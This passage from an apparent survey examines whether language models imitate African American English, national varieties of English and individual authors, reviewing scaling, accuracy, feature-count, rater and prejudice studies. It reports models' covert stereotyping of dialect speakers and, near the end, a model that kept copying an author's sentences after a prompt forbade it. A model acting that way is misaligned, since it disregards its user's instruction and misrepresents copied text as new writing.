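The hardest confound to remove is the text's own unpredictability, which would leave even a perfect model with some unknown amount of loss. Training each model a little further on separate samples of both varieties partly addresses this, because any loss it removes on the test text was not due to that unpredictability. If the extra training lowers loss by 0.40 bits per byte on the dialect text and 0.10 on the standard text, the original model probably had more left to learn about the dialect, even if the dialect text is also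 harder to predict.

### Early tests on tweets

DeepMind published the first well-known test across sizes in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). Rae and colleagues measured perplexity on TwitterAAE for a family of base models ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion (Gopher). Every model had higher perplexity on the AAE-aligned tweets than on the White-aligned ones. Perplexity fell at roughly the same rate for both as the models grew, and Rae and colleagues concluded that the gap does not close with scale.

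Whether a model improves at "the same rate" on both groups' tweets depends on the measure. Rae and colleagues compared percentage falls in perplexity, which are equal when the absolute falls in log loss are equal. Suppose a small model's loss is 4 bits per token on White-aligned tweets and 5 on AAE-aligned ones, and a larger model halves both perplexities. The losses become 3 and 4 bits, so the gap is still one bit, but the ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.33. By the ratio that Held and colleagues prefer, Gopher's result would count as AAE falling behind. If the extra bit is there because AAE-aligned tweets are inherently harder to predict, the same result would count as equal progress in imitating both groups.

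*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a comparison of many developers' models, reported the same kind of gap in bits per byte. OPT, a base model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, had a loss of 1.506 on the White-aligned tweets and 2.114 on the AAE-aligned ones, a ratio of 1.40. A very large model can therefore still have a wide gap, but we can't tell from one model whether the gap changes with size. Magnusson and colleagues also found that HELM's code mistakenly loaded emojis in these tweets as hexadecimal strings, which could distort the gap if one group used more emojis than the other.

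Paloma includes a corrected version of TwitterAAE among its 16 sources. Magnusson and colleagues report that loss falls on nearly all of Paloma's 546 kinds of text as parameters or training tokens increase, so models rarely get worse on a whole group's text. But about 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary occur so often that they account for roughly half of the total loss, so the average can hide worse predictions of other entries. They also found that larger models do worse on some vocabulary entries in the AAE-aligned tweets, even though the total loss falls. We would expect this pattern if larger models were learning the ordinary words in dialect text and neglecting its markers.

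Dunn and colleagues studied the English of whole populations rather than AAE. They collected tweets around 927 airports in 130 countries and assembled more than 86,000 samples, each containing 250 keyword tweets. They then measured perplexity with six base models, three from OPT and three from BLOOM, a multilingual family. The models had between 350 million and about 3 billion parameters. To compare countries, they expressed each score in standard deviations from the model's own average, so a negative score means the model predicts tweets from that place better than average.

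| Country | Score for the largest OPT model tested |
|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 |
| Australia | −0.23 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 |
| India | 1.06 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 |

The pattern across countries hardly changed with model size. The scores of the three OPT models correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with one another, and only the smallest BLOOM model differed from the rest. Dunn and colleagues conclude that size does not change the overall skew, which is true of the ranking. But because the scores are standardised, they would stay the same even if every country's distance from the average doubled, so they can't show whether the gaps widened or narrowed.

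They also looked for a cause and found no clear relationship between a country's score and its population or wealth, or between a city's score and its international air traffic. A cause is hard to find partly because perplexity depends on both grammar and knowledge of the world. A tweet from Kuala Lumpur may have a high loss because of its English or because it names a local shopping centre.

### National varieties across 255 models

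The relative scaling study by Held and colleagues is the most careful test to date. It covers 255 base models, 85 trained on each of three corpora. CommonPile consists of openly licensed and public-domain text, DCLM Baseline of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC of web pages plus machine-written rephrasings. The test text comes from the International Corpus of English (ICE), which samples about a million words from each country following the same plan. Held and colleagues used only the written part because the spoken part for the United States isn't available.

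Loss fell for every variety. What happened to the gap with US English varied by country:

| Variety | Change in the gap for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singapore | roughly unchanged (0 to 0.1) |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points |

The ranges cover the three corpora. (A narrowing gap has a plus sign in the paper's percentages but a negative Δβ.) The direction for each country was the same on every corpus, so the result doesn't depend on one developer's choice of web pages. But the test texts were also the same each time, so the three corpora aren't independent replications.

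These changes are small, but they can reorder the varieties. In the models trained on DCLM, the loss for Canadian English starts out higher than for Sri Lankan English and falls below it at about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. As a second example, Held and colleagues say that Singapore starts behind Nigeria in the CommonPile models and overtakes it at 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. This is hard to reconcile with the results at 10^20, where Singapore is about 2% behind the United States and Nigeria about 5%, because the slopes are too gentle for a three-point gap to open so soon after the lines cross.

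The text's own unpredictability may account for some of the widening, but not for the differences between countries. Suppose a variety's text has a loss 3% above that of US text purely because it is harder to predict, and the US loss falls by 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. If the gap in bits stays the same, one tenfold increase raises it from 3.0% to 3.3% of the US loss, about as much as the smallest change for Nigeria. A gap of this kind can only widen as a percentage, but Canada's narrowed, and Singapore's stayed flat although it began at about the same size as Nigeria's.

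Differences in subject matter are a more serious rival explanation. ICE matches the kinds of writing across countries, but a Nigerian newspaper still reports on Nigerian politicians. A larger model that learns facts about Canada faster than facts about Nigeria would produce this pattern even if it learned nothing about either country's grammar. Rerunning the test with names removed, or reporting the loss on names separately, would help settle this.

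Held and colleagues attribute the differences in slope to how well each country is represented in the training text. Across the ten ICE corpora, a country's slope correlates at 0.82 to 0.84 with its estimated number of English-speaking internet users, and a country with ten times as many users has a slope that is better by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The gap at the smallest scale does not clearly correlate with the number of users. Dunn and colleagues likewise could not explain the level of their scores by population, which suggests that a test at a single model size may miss an effect of representation altogether.

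With only ten points, however, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.4 to 0.96. Countries with many English speakers online also differ from the others in wealth, how many people speak English at home and how closely their English resembles American English. The user counts date from when linguists collected each corpus, so they are only a rough guide to who wrote the training text.

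Held and colleagues then varied parameters and training tokens separately. With the amount of training text fixed, larger models showed much the same shifts between countries as in the main experiment. With the model fixed at 40 million parameters, more training text improved all varieties together and left the gaps almost unchanged. They conclude that the number of parameters drives the shifts. (The paper is unclear about how much text the first test used: the main text gives 10 billion tokens and a caption about 500 million.)

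This is surprising, because only more text gives a model more Nigerian English to learn from. The reason may be that a model of 40 million parameters has no room to use the extra examples. If so, the result would not carry over to larger models, and repeating the test with a billion parameters would show whether it does. The finding also weakens one reason for dismissing Gopher's result, which is that DeepMind varied only the number of parameters. Changing the number of parameters alone was enough to shift the gaps between countries, so the two studies' results more likely differ because of the text, the groups or the measure.

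The study has two limits that matter for minority writers. ICE samples people with at least a high-school education, whose written English is probably closer to the international standard than most people's. The gaps of 2% for Singapore and 5% for Nigeria are much smaller than HELM's 40% for tweets, although the HELM figure comes from different models. Held and colleagues also did not test AAE.

The models are also small. By the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the best model at the largest budget, 10^20 FLOPs, has about 900 million parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 360,000 times as much compute. If Nigeria's gap kept widening at the measured rate up to that scale, it would grow by another 2 to 4 percentage points, but nobody has checked whether the rate stays constant. Held and colleagues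 have released all their models, so anyone with a well-matched AAE corpus could at least measure the AAE gap at these small sizes.

### Tracing the gap from tokenizer to training

In a study published in August 2026, Yang investigated where the gap with SAE arises. The study uses parallel texts throughout, including 1,200 reasoning questions in SAE and AAE versions from the ReDial benchmark. Yang first used a separate model that scores text similarity to check that the pairs in two other parallel sets share a meaning. Tweets and their SAE rewrites scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

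Yang then measured the loss of nine base models on the reasoning questions. The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and had between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Every model had a higher loss on the AAE versions, by 0.68 to 0.95 bits per token, with an average of 0.81. Yang found that the gap persisted regardless of family or size. As with Gopher, a constant gap means that the ratio of the two losses rises if the larger models have lower loss overall. The gap in bits per byte could behave differently, though, because the AAE versions may have a different number of tokens and bytes.

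The tokenizer may contribute to the gap. Across the seven tokenizers that Yang compared, AAE tweets took 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE rewrites. But token counts are evidently a poor guide to how well a model predicts a dialect. In rule-generated text, Appalachian and Chicano English also took more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. Yet Singaporean English was the hardest of the five dialects for the models to predict, with a median perplexity 4.9 times that of SAE.

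Yang also tested the tokenizer by feeding text to nine post-trained models one character at a time. If tokenization caused the gap, this should have removed it. Instead, the accuracy gap between SAE and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall effect. With either form of input, the models' next-token predictions were also more uncertain for the AAE text than for the matching SAE text in 93% of pairs. The way the tokenizer splits AAE at test time therefore can't be the only cause of the gap. Tokenization could still contribute, because the models were trained on text split in the usual way.

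For the training stage, Yang went back to the nine base models and compared gradients. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. If a model treated the two versions of a question as the same lesson, their gradients should point in similar directions. The similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones:

| Pair of texts | Average similarity of gradients |
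|---|---|
| Two unrelated SAE questions | 0.57 |
| SAE question and a copy with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| SAE question and a copy with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| SAE question and its AAE version | 0.35 |
| SAE question and a copy with random capitals | 0.34 |

Changing the dialect altered the training signal more than changing the question did. The measurements don't establish Yang's inference that dialect text is harder to learn from. A model that knows little about AAE has different things to learn from an AAE text than from an SAE one, so the gradients should differ. Random capitals have a slightly larger effect than dialect, which suggests that the measure mostly picks up how unfamiliar a text looks. The results do support the narrower point that training on SAE probably does little to teach a model how to say the same thing in AAE.

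The models can distinguish the two varieties. A simple classifier that read the post-trained models' internal state as they answered could identify the question's dialect at least 99% of the time with ordinary tokens. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so this doesn't prove that the models use the information. But it does make it more likely that they have difficulty because they lack knowledge of the dialect than because they fail to recognize it.

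### Accuracy on questions in dialect

Accuracy tests measure comprehension by checking whether a model can still answer a question asked in dialect. A model could pass and still be unable to write the dialect, so the evidence on imitation is indirect. However, these tests cover larger models than the loss measurements made since Gopher and HELM, and some suggest that accuracy gaps shrink as models grow.

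Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to convert multiple-choice questions into six dialects. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. The last is a post-trained model of undisclosed size, and the paper doesn't state whether the other two were base versions. Two of the benchmarks were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions from Google users, and MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the question was in AAE:

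| Questions | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, all | −3.6 | −2.8 | −1.9 |
| BoolQ, those answered correctly in SAE | −14.1 | −8.1 | −5.0 |
| MMLU, all | +0.1 | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| MMLU, those answered correctly in SAE | −15.6 | −7.7 | −7.7 |

Three of the four rows suggest that larger models handle AAE better. On the full set of MMLU questions, however, the gap between SAE and AAE grows with model size. This is probably because Gemma answered only 34% of these questions correctly in SAE, when guessing would give 25%, and so had little accuracy to lose in AAE.

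Pan, Choi and colleagues prefer the figures for questions that a model got right in SAE, but these are biased in favour of larger models. If Gemma knew 12% of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest, it would score 34%, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be luck. Any rewording, even one that stayed in SAE, might turn some of those lucky guesses into wrong ones. If Gemma guessed afresh on a third of them, its accuracy on this subset would fall by about 16 points, which is its entire loss. A fair comparison across sizes needs an SAE paraphrase as a control.

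Yang's study includes a rough version of such a control. Converting reasoning questions to AAE lowered post-trained models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random character noise and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. Dialect therefore has a larger effect than an arbitrary change to the text. Pan, Choi and colleagues found that much of the dialect effect comes from a few rules. In the American dialects, using "it" for "there" ("it's a difference between them"), omitting "is" and using "y'all" could each account for 64% to 85% of the accuracy lost on the questions where they applied.

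Yang's results on ReDial when models reasoned step by step are the best figures for the effect of size within a model family. All eight models were post-trained, and each row below lists the smaller model before the larger one. The last column is the error rate on AAE divided by the error rate on SAE, calculated from Yang's accuracy figures.

| Family | Points of accuracy lost on AAE | Ratio of error rates |
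|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 5.7 → 4.4 | 1.13 → 1.17 |
| Gemma 3, 12 to 27 billion | 4.2 → 1.6 | 1.12 → 1.05 |
| Qwen 3, 8 to 27 billion | 1.5 → 4.4 | 1.08 → 1.57 |
| GPT-5.5 mini to GPT-5.5 | 3.4 → 3.1 | 1.34 → 1.35 |

Every model did worse on AAE than on SAE. The gap in points shrinks with size in three of the four families, but the ratio of error rates falls only in Gemma, because the larger models also make fewer mistakes on SAE. Most of these changes are too small to interpret. If a model gets only one of the two versions of a question right 10% of the time, each gap has a standard error of about 0.9 points with 1,200 questions, and the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Only the changes for Gemma and Qwen are more than twice that, and the gap shrinks in Gemma but grows in Qwen.

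## Judging the dialect that models write

A model that predicts a dialect well may still overuse its markers when writing, because getting the frequency of a rare feature wrong adds little to log loss. Suppose AAE speakers use habitual "be" for 3 tokens in every 1,000, and a model predicts it at a rate of 6 in 1,000. Text sampled from the model would use it twice as often as real speakers do, which a native speaker might well notice, but the error would add only about 0.0013 bits per token, or 0.03% of a total loss of 4 bits.

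Text like this is a caricature because it overuses the features that outsiders associate with a dialect and often neglects the others. It fails as imitation even if every sentence is grammatical. To detect caricature, a tester has to compare text the model has written with what native speakers write or say.

### Counting features

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) counted seven grammatical features of AAE in human text and in text by three post-trained models. The human text came from 272 interviews with native speakers and about 111,000 tweets from TwitterAAE. Each model wrote imitations of both. The table shows the number of uses per 10,000 sentences for four of the features.

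| Feature and setting | Human text | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 159 | 254 | 0.7 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 881 | 202 | 116 |
| Habitual "be", interviews | 30 | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44 | 4 | 36 | 88 |
| Negative concord ("I don't never"), interviews | 515 | 231 | 188 | 23 |
| Negative concord, tweets | 250 | 267 | 72 | 205 |
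| "Done" for a completed action ("I done lost my wallet"), interviews | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| "Done" for a completed action, tweets | 14 | 66 | 13 | 3 |

The models underuse dialect features more often than they overuse them, but no model underuses them all. Llama's tweets use "ain't" nearly four times as often as real tweets do, and habitual "be" a tenth as often. In interviews, people used double modals such as "might can" 26 times per 10,000 sentences, while all three models almost never used them. The models come from different families, so the differences between them can't be attributed to size.

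The interview prompt may explain some of the shortfall. It specified natural, conversational speech by an African American from a particular city but, unlike the tweet prompt, didn't name AAE. Many African Americans use little AAE, so GPT-4o mini's nearly standard interviews don't show that it can't write the dialect, and its tweets contain about 160 times as many uses of "ain't" as the interviews do.

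Rates per sentence also depend on what a text is about. Habitual "be" describes present habits, but the prompt asked for a life story, most of which happened in the past. Sociolinguists therefore often divide the uses of a feature by the number of places where the speaker could have used it. If speakers use "be" for 30 of the 100 present habits they mention, and a model uses it for 12 of 40, the model has 60% fewer uses but the same 30% rate.

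Dunlap and McCoy controlled for context more simply, by comparing rates for each of the ten grammatical subjects that people most often used with each feature. In tweets, Gemma and Llama used habitual "be" with only one of the ten, "I", while people also used it with "they", "she", "people" and others. Llama's tweets contain only about 17 instances, so chance could explain why some subjects are missing. Gemma's contain about 240, so it has probably learned the feature without learning which subjects speakers use it with.

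The feature detectors need a stricter check than the study reports. On a small hand-labelled sample, they were right at least 96% of the time. That is weak evidence for rare features, because a detector can score well without finding any. Habitual "be" occurs in about 0.3% of interview sentences, so a detector that never found it would be about 99.7% accurate. A tester should report how many real instances the detector missed and how many of its finds were wrong.

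### Asking native speakers

Native speakers can notice errors that lists of dialect features omit. In 2023, *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* asked speakers of African American English (AAE) to rate texts that models had translated from standard English into AAE or the reverse. The raters scored each text from 1 to 5 on how human-like it seemed, how well it fitted the intended dialect, and how well it preserved the original's meaning and tone. They also rated human translations as a baseline. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all scored lower for human-likeness and dialect when writing AAE than when writing standard English. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were post-trained, and the study doesn't specify which version of GPT-3 it used.

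One of its examples resembles what Dunlap and McCoy later counted in Llama's tweets. A real text began "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone". Given the standard English version, ChatGPT wrote "Since Red ain't around, my head ain't right", using "ain't" twice where the original had twice omitted "is". In another example, ChatGPT used "shorty" to mean a young person, though the word more commonly means a girlfriend. These models are old now, and translating is harder than imitating in one way, because the model must also preserve someone else's meaning.

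The wording of the question put to judges matters a lot. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in nine national varieties of English, built with the help of native linguists. For some varieties, the linguists thought an AI assistant should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database. Native speakers of six varieties then compared two versions of an assistant's replies, one limited to features the linguists had approved for assistants and one with the grammar that users might produce. They preferred the restrained version in 81% of pairs and the fuller one in 4%.

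That is a sensible way to design an assistant but would be a poor test of imitation, because a model that wrote hardly any dialect would do well on it. A better test would have raters read an unlabelled mix of real and generated texts and judge whether a speaker of the dialect could have written each one.

### Staying in the dialect

A model that can write AAE on request may still drift into SAE when it continues someone's text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six post-trained models for this. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE, and the researchers split each tweet and its translation into an opening and an ending at a matching point. Each of the six models then scored both endings after both openings. For example, after the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", the AAE ending was "Imma stay in my room" and the SAE ending began "I'm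 going to stay".

All six models had lower perplexity on the SAE endings, even after AAE openings. In a separate multiple-choice test, the models picked the ending that best followed the opening:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Chose AAE after SAE opening | Chose AAE after AAE opening | Log-probability advantage of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (14) | 20% | 30% | 70.8 |
| Phi-4 (14) | 21% | 40% | 60.6 |
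| Mistral Small 3.1 (24) | 29% | 43% | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 34% | 63% | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32) | 51% | 51% | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 39% | 45% | 34.9 |

The last column adds up SAE's advantage after both kinds of opening. This total is smallest for the largest model but shows no steady trend with size, since it ranges from 57 to 89 among the four models with 14 to 27 billion parameters. The two tests also give conflicting results. Gemma best matched the opening's dialect in multiple choice but had the largest SAE advantage in log-probability.

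The log-probability measure has a flaw that could make even a faithful model appear biased. AAE tweets vary more in spelling than standard text, so the probability of an AAE ending is divided among many near-equivalent versions. For example, a model might continue an AAE opening in AAE 80% of the time, spread evenly over 16 ways of writing the same thing, and in SAE 20% of the time, always in the same words. The SAE ending would have a probability of 20% and each AAE ending only 5%. The measure would suggest a four-to-one preference for SAE, although 80% of the model's samples would be in AAE.

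The SAE endings have another advantage, because a language model wrote them and such text tends to be easy for other models to predict. Scoring the corpus's machine-written AAE versions of the same tweets would be one way to check how much this matters. It would also help to measure how far an AAE opening shifts the odds towards an AAE ending, because any fixed advantage SAE has from spelling or machine translation cancels out of that measure.

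The multiple-choice result also depends on where the tweets are cut. When the researchers cut each tweet near its midpoint instead, all six models chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening in 55% to 66% of cases. They attribute the change to bad joins. The SAE half of a pair may repeat or drop a word at the cut, which makes a model less likely to choose it regardless of dialect. They rely mainly on the log-probability measure, which barely changed under other cuts.

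In all six models, the SAE advantage was largest in tweets with negative concord, such as "ain't nobody". Markers before the verb, as in "she done finished", had the next largest effect in most models, while habitual "be" and non-standard auxiliaries had smaller effects. Negative concord also fell furthest below human rates in Dunlap and McCoy's interviews. But tweets with negative concord may differ from others in length, topic or spelling, so a cleaner test would change only that feature.

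Three native AAE speakers from the research team compared the models' continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing how the models had produced them. Their main complaint was exaggeration, which they flagged in 35% of the ordinary continuations. So the models often overdid the dialect when they wrote it, even though they gave too little probability to real AAE. The raters didn't score real tweets in this comparison, so we don't know how many of those they would have flagged.

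The other continuations came from the same models with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal state as it generates text. The researchers found the direction by averaging the difference between the model's states on AAE and SAE versions of the same texts. Raters flagged only 5% of the steered continuations as exaggerated. They judged the steered text the better dialect match in 73% of cases and the ordinary text the better match in 10%. Since steering involves no further training, the models must already have encoded more about AAE than their ordinary output showed.

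Post-training may have suppressed that knowledge, since the reward models developers use to score answers also tend to give lower scores to AAE. The audit can't test this because it includes no base models. Base versions of several of its models are public, so repeating the measurements on them would be fairly easy.

### Size and the default to American or British English

DialectLLM gives clearer evidence about size, although it tests recognition of national varieties and not free writing in AAE. Oh and colleagues had 17 assistants, from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters up to Claude Opus 4.1, identify the variety in a conversation and choose the reply that fitted it. Accuracy rose with size and levelled off at around 70%, which was about Claude Opus 4.1's score. Qwen3 8B was right about a third of the time. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the sizes at the top of the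 curve are estimates.

The smallest models mostly guessed a variety with plenty of training text, and larger models did so less. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model under 8 billion parameters identified the variety less accurately than a program that always answered "British" would have. Models tended to mistake Scottish, Irish and Indian English for British, and Philippine and Canadian English for American. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly 33% of the time and called it American 31% of the time. For Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, the figures were 15% and 69%.

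Held and colleagues found that Canadian text became easier to predict relative to US text as models grew. A model can still treat Canadian English as American while predicting it well, because the two varieties share most of their vocabulary and grammar. If it writes Canadian English with American spelling, it gets wrong one of the features that distinguish it.

Training data made more difference than size. After fine-tuning on DialectLLM conversations, Qwen3 8B went from about 30% accuracy to about 90% on short conversations, well above the largest models. Much of this gain may come from learning to spot the rules that Oh and colleagues used to generate the data. But the model also improved from 39% to 58% on real text from six countries, which suggests that a lack of examples had limited it more than its capacity had.

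### What a model associates with the dialect

A model's attitude to speakers of a dialect is a separate matter from its skill at imitating them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, measured attitudes with a method they call matched guise probing. It adapts an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters. The researchers put a tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. They repeated this with an SAE translation of the tweet. For each adjective x, the association with AAE is

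q(x) = average of log [ p(x | AAE tweet) / p(x | SAE tweet) ]

The prompt never mentions race. A positive q(x) means AAE makes the adjective more likely. The researchers also ran a version with unrelated AAE and SAE tweets, which is less controlled but closer to how topics vary with dialect in practice.

The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to AAE resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that US students reported in 1933, but were even more negative. When the prompt mentioned race explicitly, most models gave far more favourable adjectives. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 69% of defendants who used AAE and 62% of those who used SAE. Other dialects and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't fully explain the results.

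Hofmann and colleagues concluded that larger models understand AAE better but hold stronger covert stereotypes. The first half of this is well supported within families. GPT-2's perplexity on AAE fell from 460 to 296 between its smallest and largest versions. For the second half, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of the same study, gives figures for each model. Stereotype strength is the average q for the 1933 stereotypes minus the average q for the other adjectives:

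| Family | Sizes in billions of parameters | Stereotype strength, smallest model first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.12, 0.35, 0.77, 1.6 | 0.087, 0.090, 0.105, 0.089 |
| T5 | 0.06, 0.22, 0.77, 2.8 | 0.005, 0.074, 0.073, 0.113 |
| RoBERTa | base and large versions | 0.118, 0.166 |
| GPT-3.5 | about 180 | 0.187 |

If the logarithms are natural, 0.089 means that AAE raises the probability of the stereotypical adjectives by about 9% relative to the others, and 0.187 means about 21%. GPT-2 is the only family of ordinary base models in the table, and its figures hardly change with size. The figures for T5 and RoBERTa do increase with size, but those models learned to fill gaps in text rather than to continue it. GPT-3.5, the only very large model, had been trained on human feedback.

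The best evidence for a size effect in base models is GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5 that was not trained with human feedback. It scored 0.153, well above any GPT-2 model and not significantly different from GPT-3.5. But GPT-3 was also trained on different text than GPT-2, so size may not be the reason. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is more informative about human feedback, which made the openly expressed stereotypes much more favourable but had no clear effect on the covert ones.

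In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer post-trained models rate AAE tweets and their SAE translations from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated the AAE versions as less articulate and less sophisticated. The gaps generally widened when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average difference between paired ratings when the tweets appeared separately, but the much larger DeepSeek-V3 had the largest when they appeared together. A comparison of model sizes should therefore use both formats.

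Naming the dialects in the prompt increased the bias further in side-by-side ratings by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. This is compatible with the finding that open mentions of race produce favourable adjectives, because developers may have trained models to speak well of Black people but not of AAE. Models seem to show a similar bias in German. According to Kondapally and colleagues, Bui and colleagues found that models attach more negative traits to writers of certain German dialects than to writers of Standard German.

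None of this shows that a model imitates AAE speakers badly. The words "A person who says this tends to be" come from someone commenting on the speaker, and commentators on the web are often prejudiced. A base model that predicts them accurately will reproduce their prejudice, and a larger model may reproduce it more accurately, even if it is also better at continuing the speaker's own words.

A model's attitude makes its imitation less faithful when it affects what the model writes as the speaker. Dunlap and McCoy saw signs of this when they read ten generated interviews from each model. The interviews often included absent fathers, gangs, poverty, and basketball or the army as an escape, and many phrases recurred from one life story to the next. The tone was also more positive than in the human text, especially for GPT-4o mini. Dunlap and McCoy didn't count the same themes in the real interviews,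 some of which presumably describe hardship too, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

### Better prediction with more caricature

A larger model could predict AAE better and also caricature it more. If a base model's probabilities after a real speaker's opening were exactly right, text sampled from them would use each dialect feature as often as real speakers do. Any caricature must therefore come from small errors on rare features, from the prompt, or from a change to the probabilities before or during sampling.

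Prompts that name the dialect may well lead models to write parody. AAE speakers don't label their tweets as AAE, and web text that carries that label is often a parody or an outsider's description. Deas and colleagues found plenty of imitation AAE in C4, and a larger model that has learned it better could respond to a label with a more skilful parody.

Sampling settings can also make a model exaggerate a dialect even when its predictions are good. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. If speakers use one dialect feature in 60% of the places where it could appear and another in 20%, a perfect model sampled this way would use the first 69% of the time and the second 6%. This shift towards the most common outputs is called sharpening, and post-training can have a similar effect. Sharpening would make a model overuse some features and underuse others,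 as in Dunlap and McCoy's counts.

To find out which of these happens, a tester could take base models of several sizes trained on the same text and measure their loss on text by known AAE speakers. Each model would then continue real openings at a temperature of 1, and the tester would count features per opportunity and have native speakers rate the results alongside real continuations. Repeating this with a prompt that only names the dialect, and again with post-trained versions, would separate the explanations:

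| What happens as models grow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Loss falls and feature rates approach the speakers' | Larger models imitate the dialect better |
| Loss falls but feature rates move away from the speakers', even after real openings | Larger base models caricature the dialect |
| Feature rates move away only when the prompt names the dialect | Larger models reproduce outsiders' versions of it |
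| Feature rates move away only in post-trained versions | Post-training causes the caricature |

None of the studies above ran this comparison, and almost all their evidence on free writing comes from post-trained models. Measuring the rate of habitual "be" to within roughly 10% takes about 100 uses. A model that used it as often as the speakers in Dunlap and McCoy's human interviews would have to write about 33,000 sentences to produce that many.

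## Judging imitation of individual authors

A tester can pool text from thousands of dialect speakers, but a single author may have left only a few thousand words. The tester has to split those words, giving the model one part as a sample and holding back the rest, preferably on different topics, as the standard for judging it. The model then either predicts the held-out text or writes something new in the author's style. Either way, the tester also needs similar writing by other people to distinguish imitation of the author from skill in the genre, because any decent product review will resemble every reviewer's writing a little.

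### Predicting an author's unseen text

Log loss on held-out text needs no judge and works directly on base models. But larger models have a lower loss on almost everyone's writing, so a lower loss doesn't show that a model has picked up this author's habits. To separate the two, the tester can score the same held-out text with nothing before it, with samples by another author in the same genre, and with samples by the author. Here are invented results in bits per byte:

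| Text in context | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Samples by another author | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Samples by the same author | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gain specific to the author | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With the author's own samples in context, the larger model's loss is 0.23 bits lower than the smaller model's. Only 0.02 bits of that comes from the larger model making better use of this particular author's text.

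The author-specific gain can still be misleading. If the samples and the held-out text mention the same camera, some of the gain comes from the topic. A model that has already learned a famous author's style may identify it within a few lines of the held-out text, in which case the samples add little. A small gain would then be a sign of good imitation, so testers should publish all three losses, not just the difference.

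### Comparing new text with the author's own

When a model writes something new, there is no correct text to score it against. Testers therefore borrow two methods from forensic linguistics. Authorship attribution means picking the most likely author from a list of candidates, and authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Traditional stylometry measures features such as common function words, punctuation marks, sentence lengths and grammatical constructions. Newer systems use a neural network trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same person.

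Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, show how to set a pass mark for verification. They used a neural system of this kind to measure the distance between pairs of reviews by 2,144 Amazon reviewers. The average distance was 0.197 for two reviews by the same person and 0.371 for two by different people, and a cut-off of 0.265 separated the two groups best. They then gave six assistants three reviews by each of 100 reviewers and asked for a new review of a different type of product. A generated review passed if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

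Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5%, and the other four models passed 1.5% or less. For every model except Gemini, the average distance from the target was greater than 0.371, so the generated reviews resembled the target's less than a random stranger's would. The pass mark was also generous, given that Gupta and Ishihara had chosen the 100 most consistent reviewers, whose own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average.

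Gemini did well largely because it copied. With a simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples, compared with 58 matches between the two halves of the authors' own reviews. Gemini still reused 690 sentences when a second prompt firmly prohibited copying. It also copied sentences with a word or two changed, for example replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in a reviewer's complaint. Any test that supplies samples therefore needs to check for reuse and compare it with how often the authors repeat themselves.

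### Everyday authors

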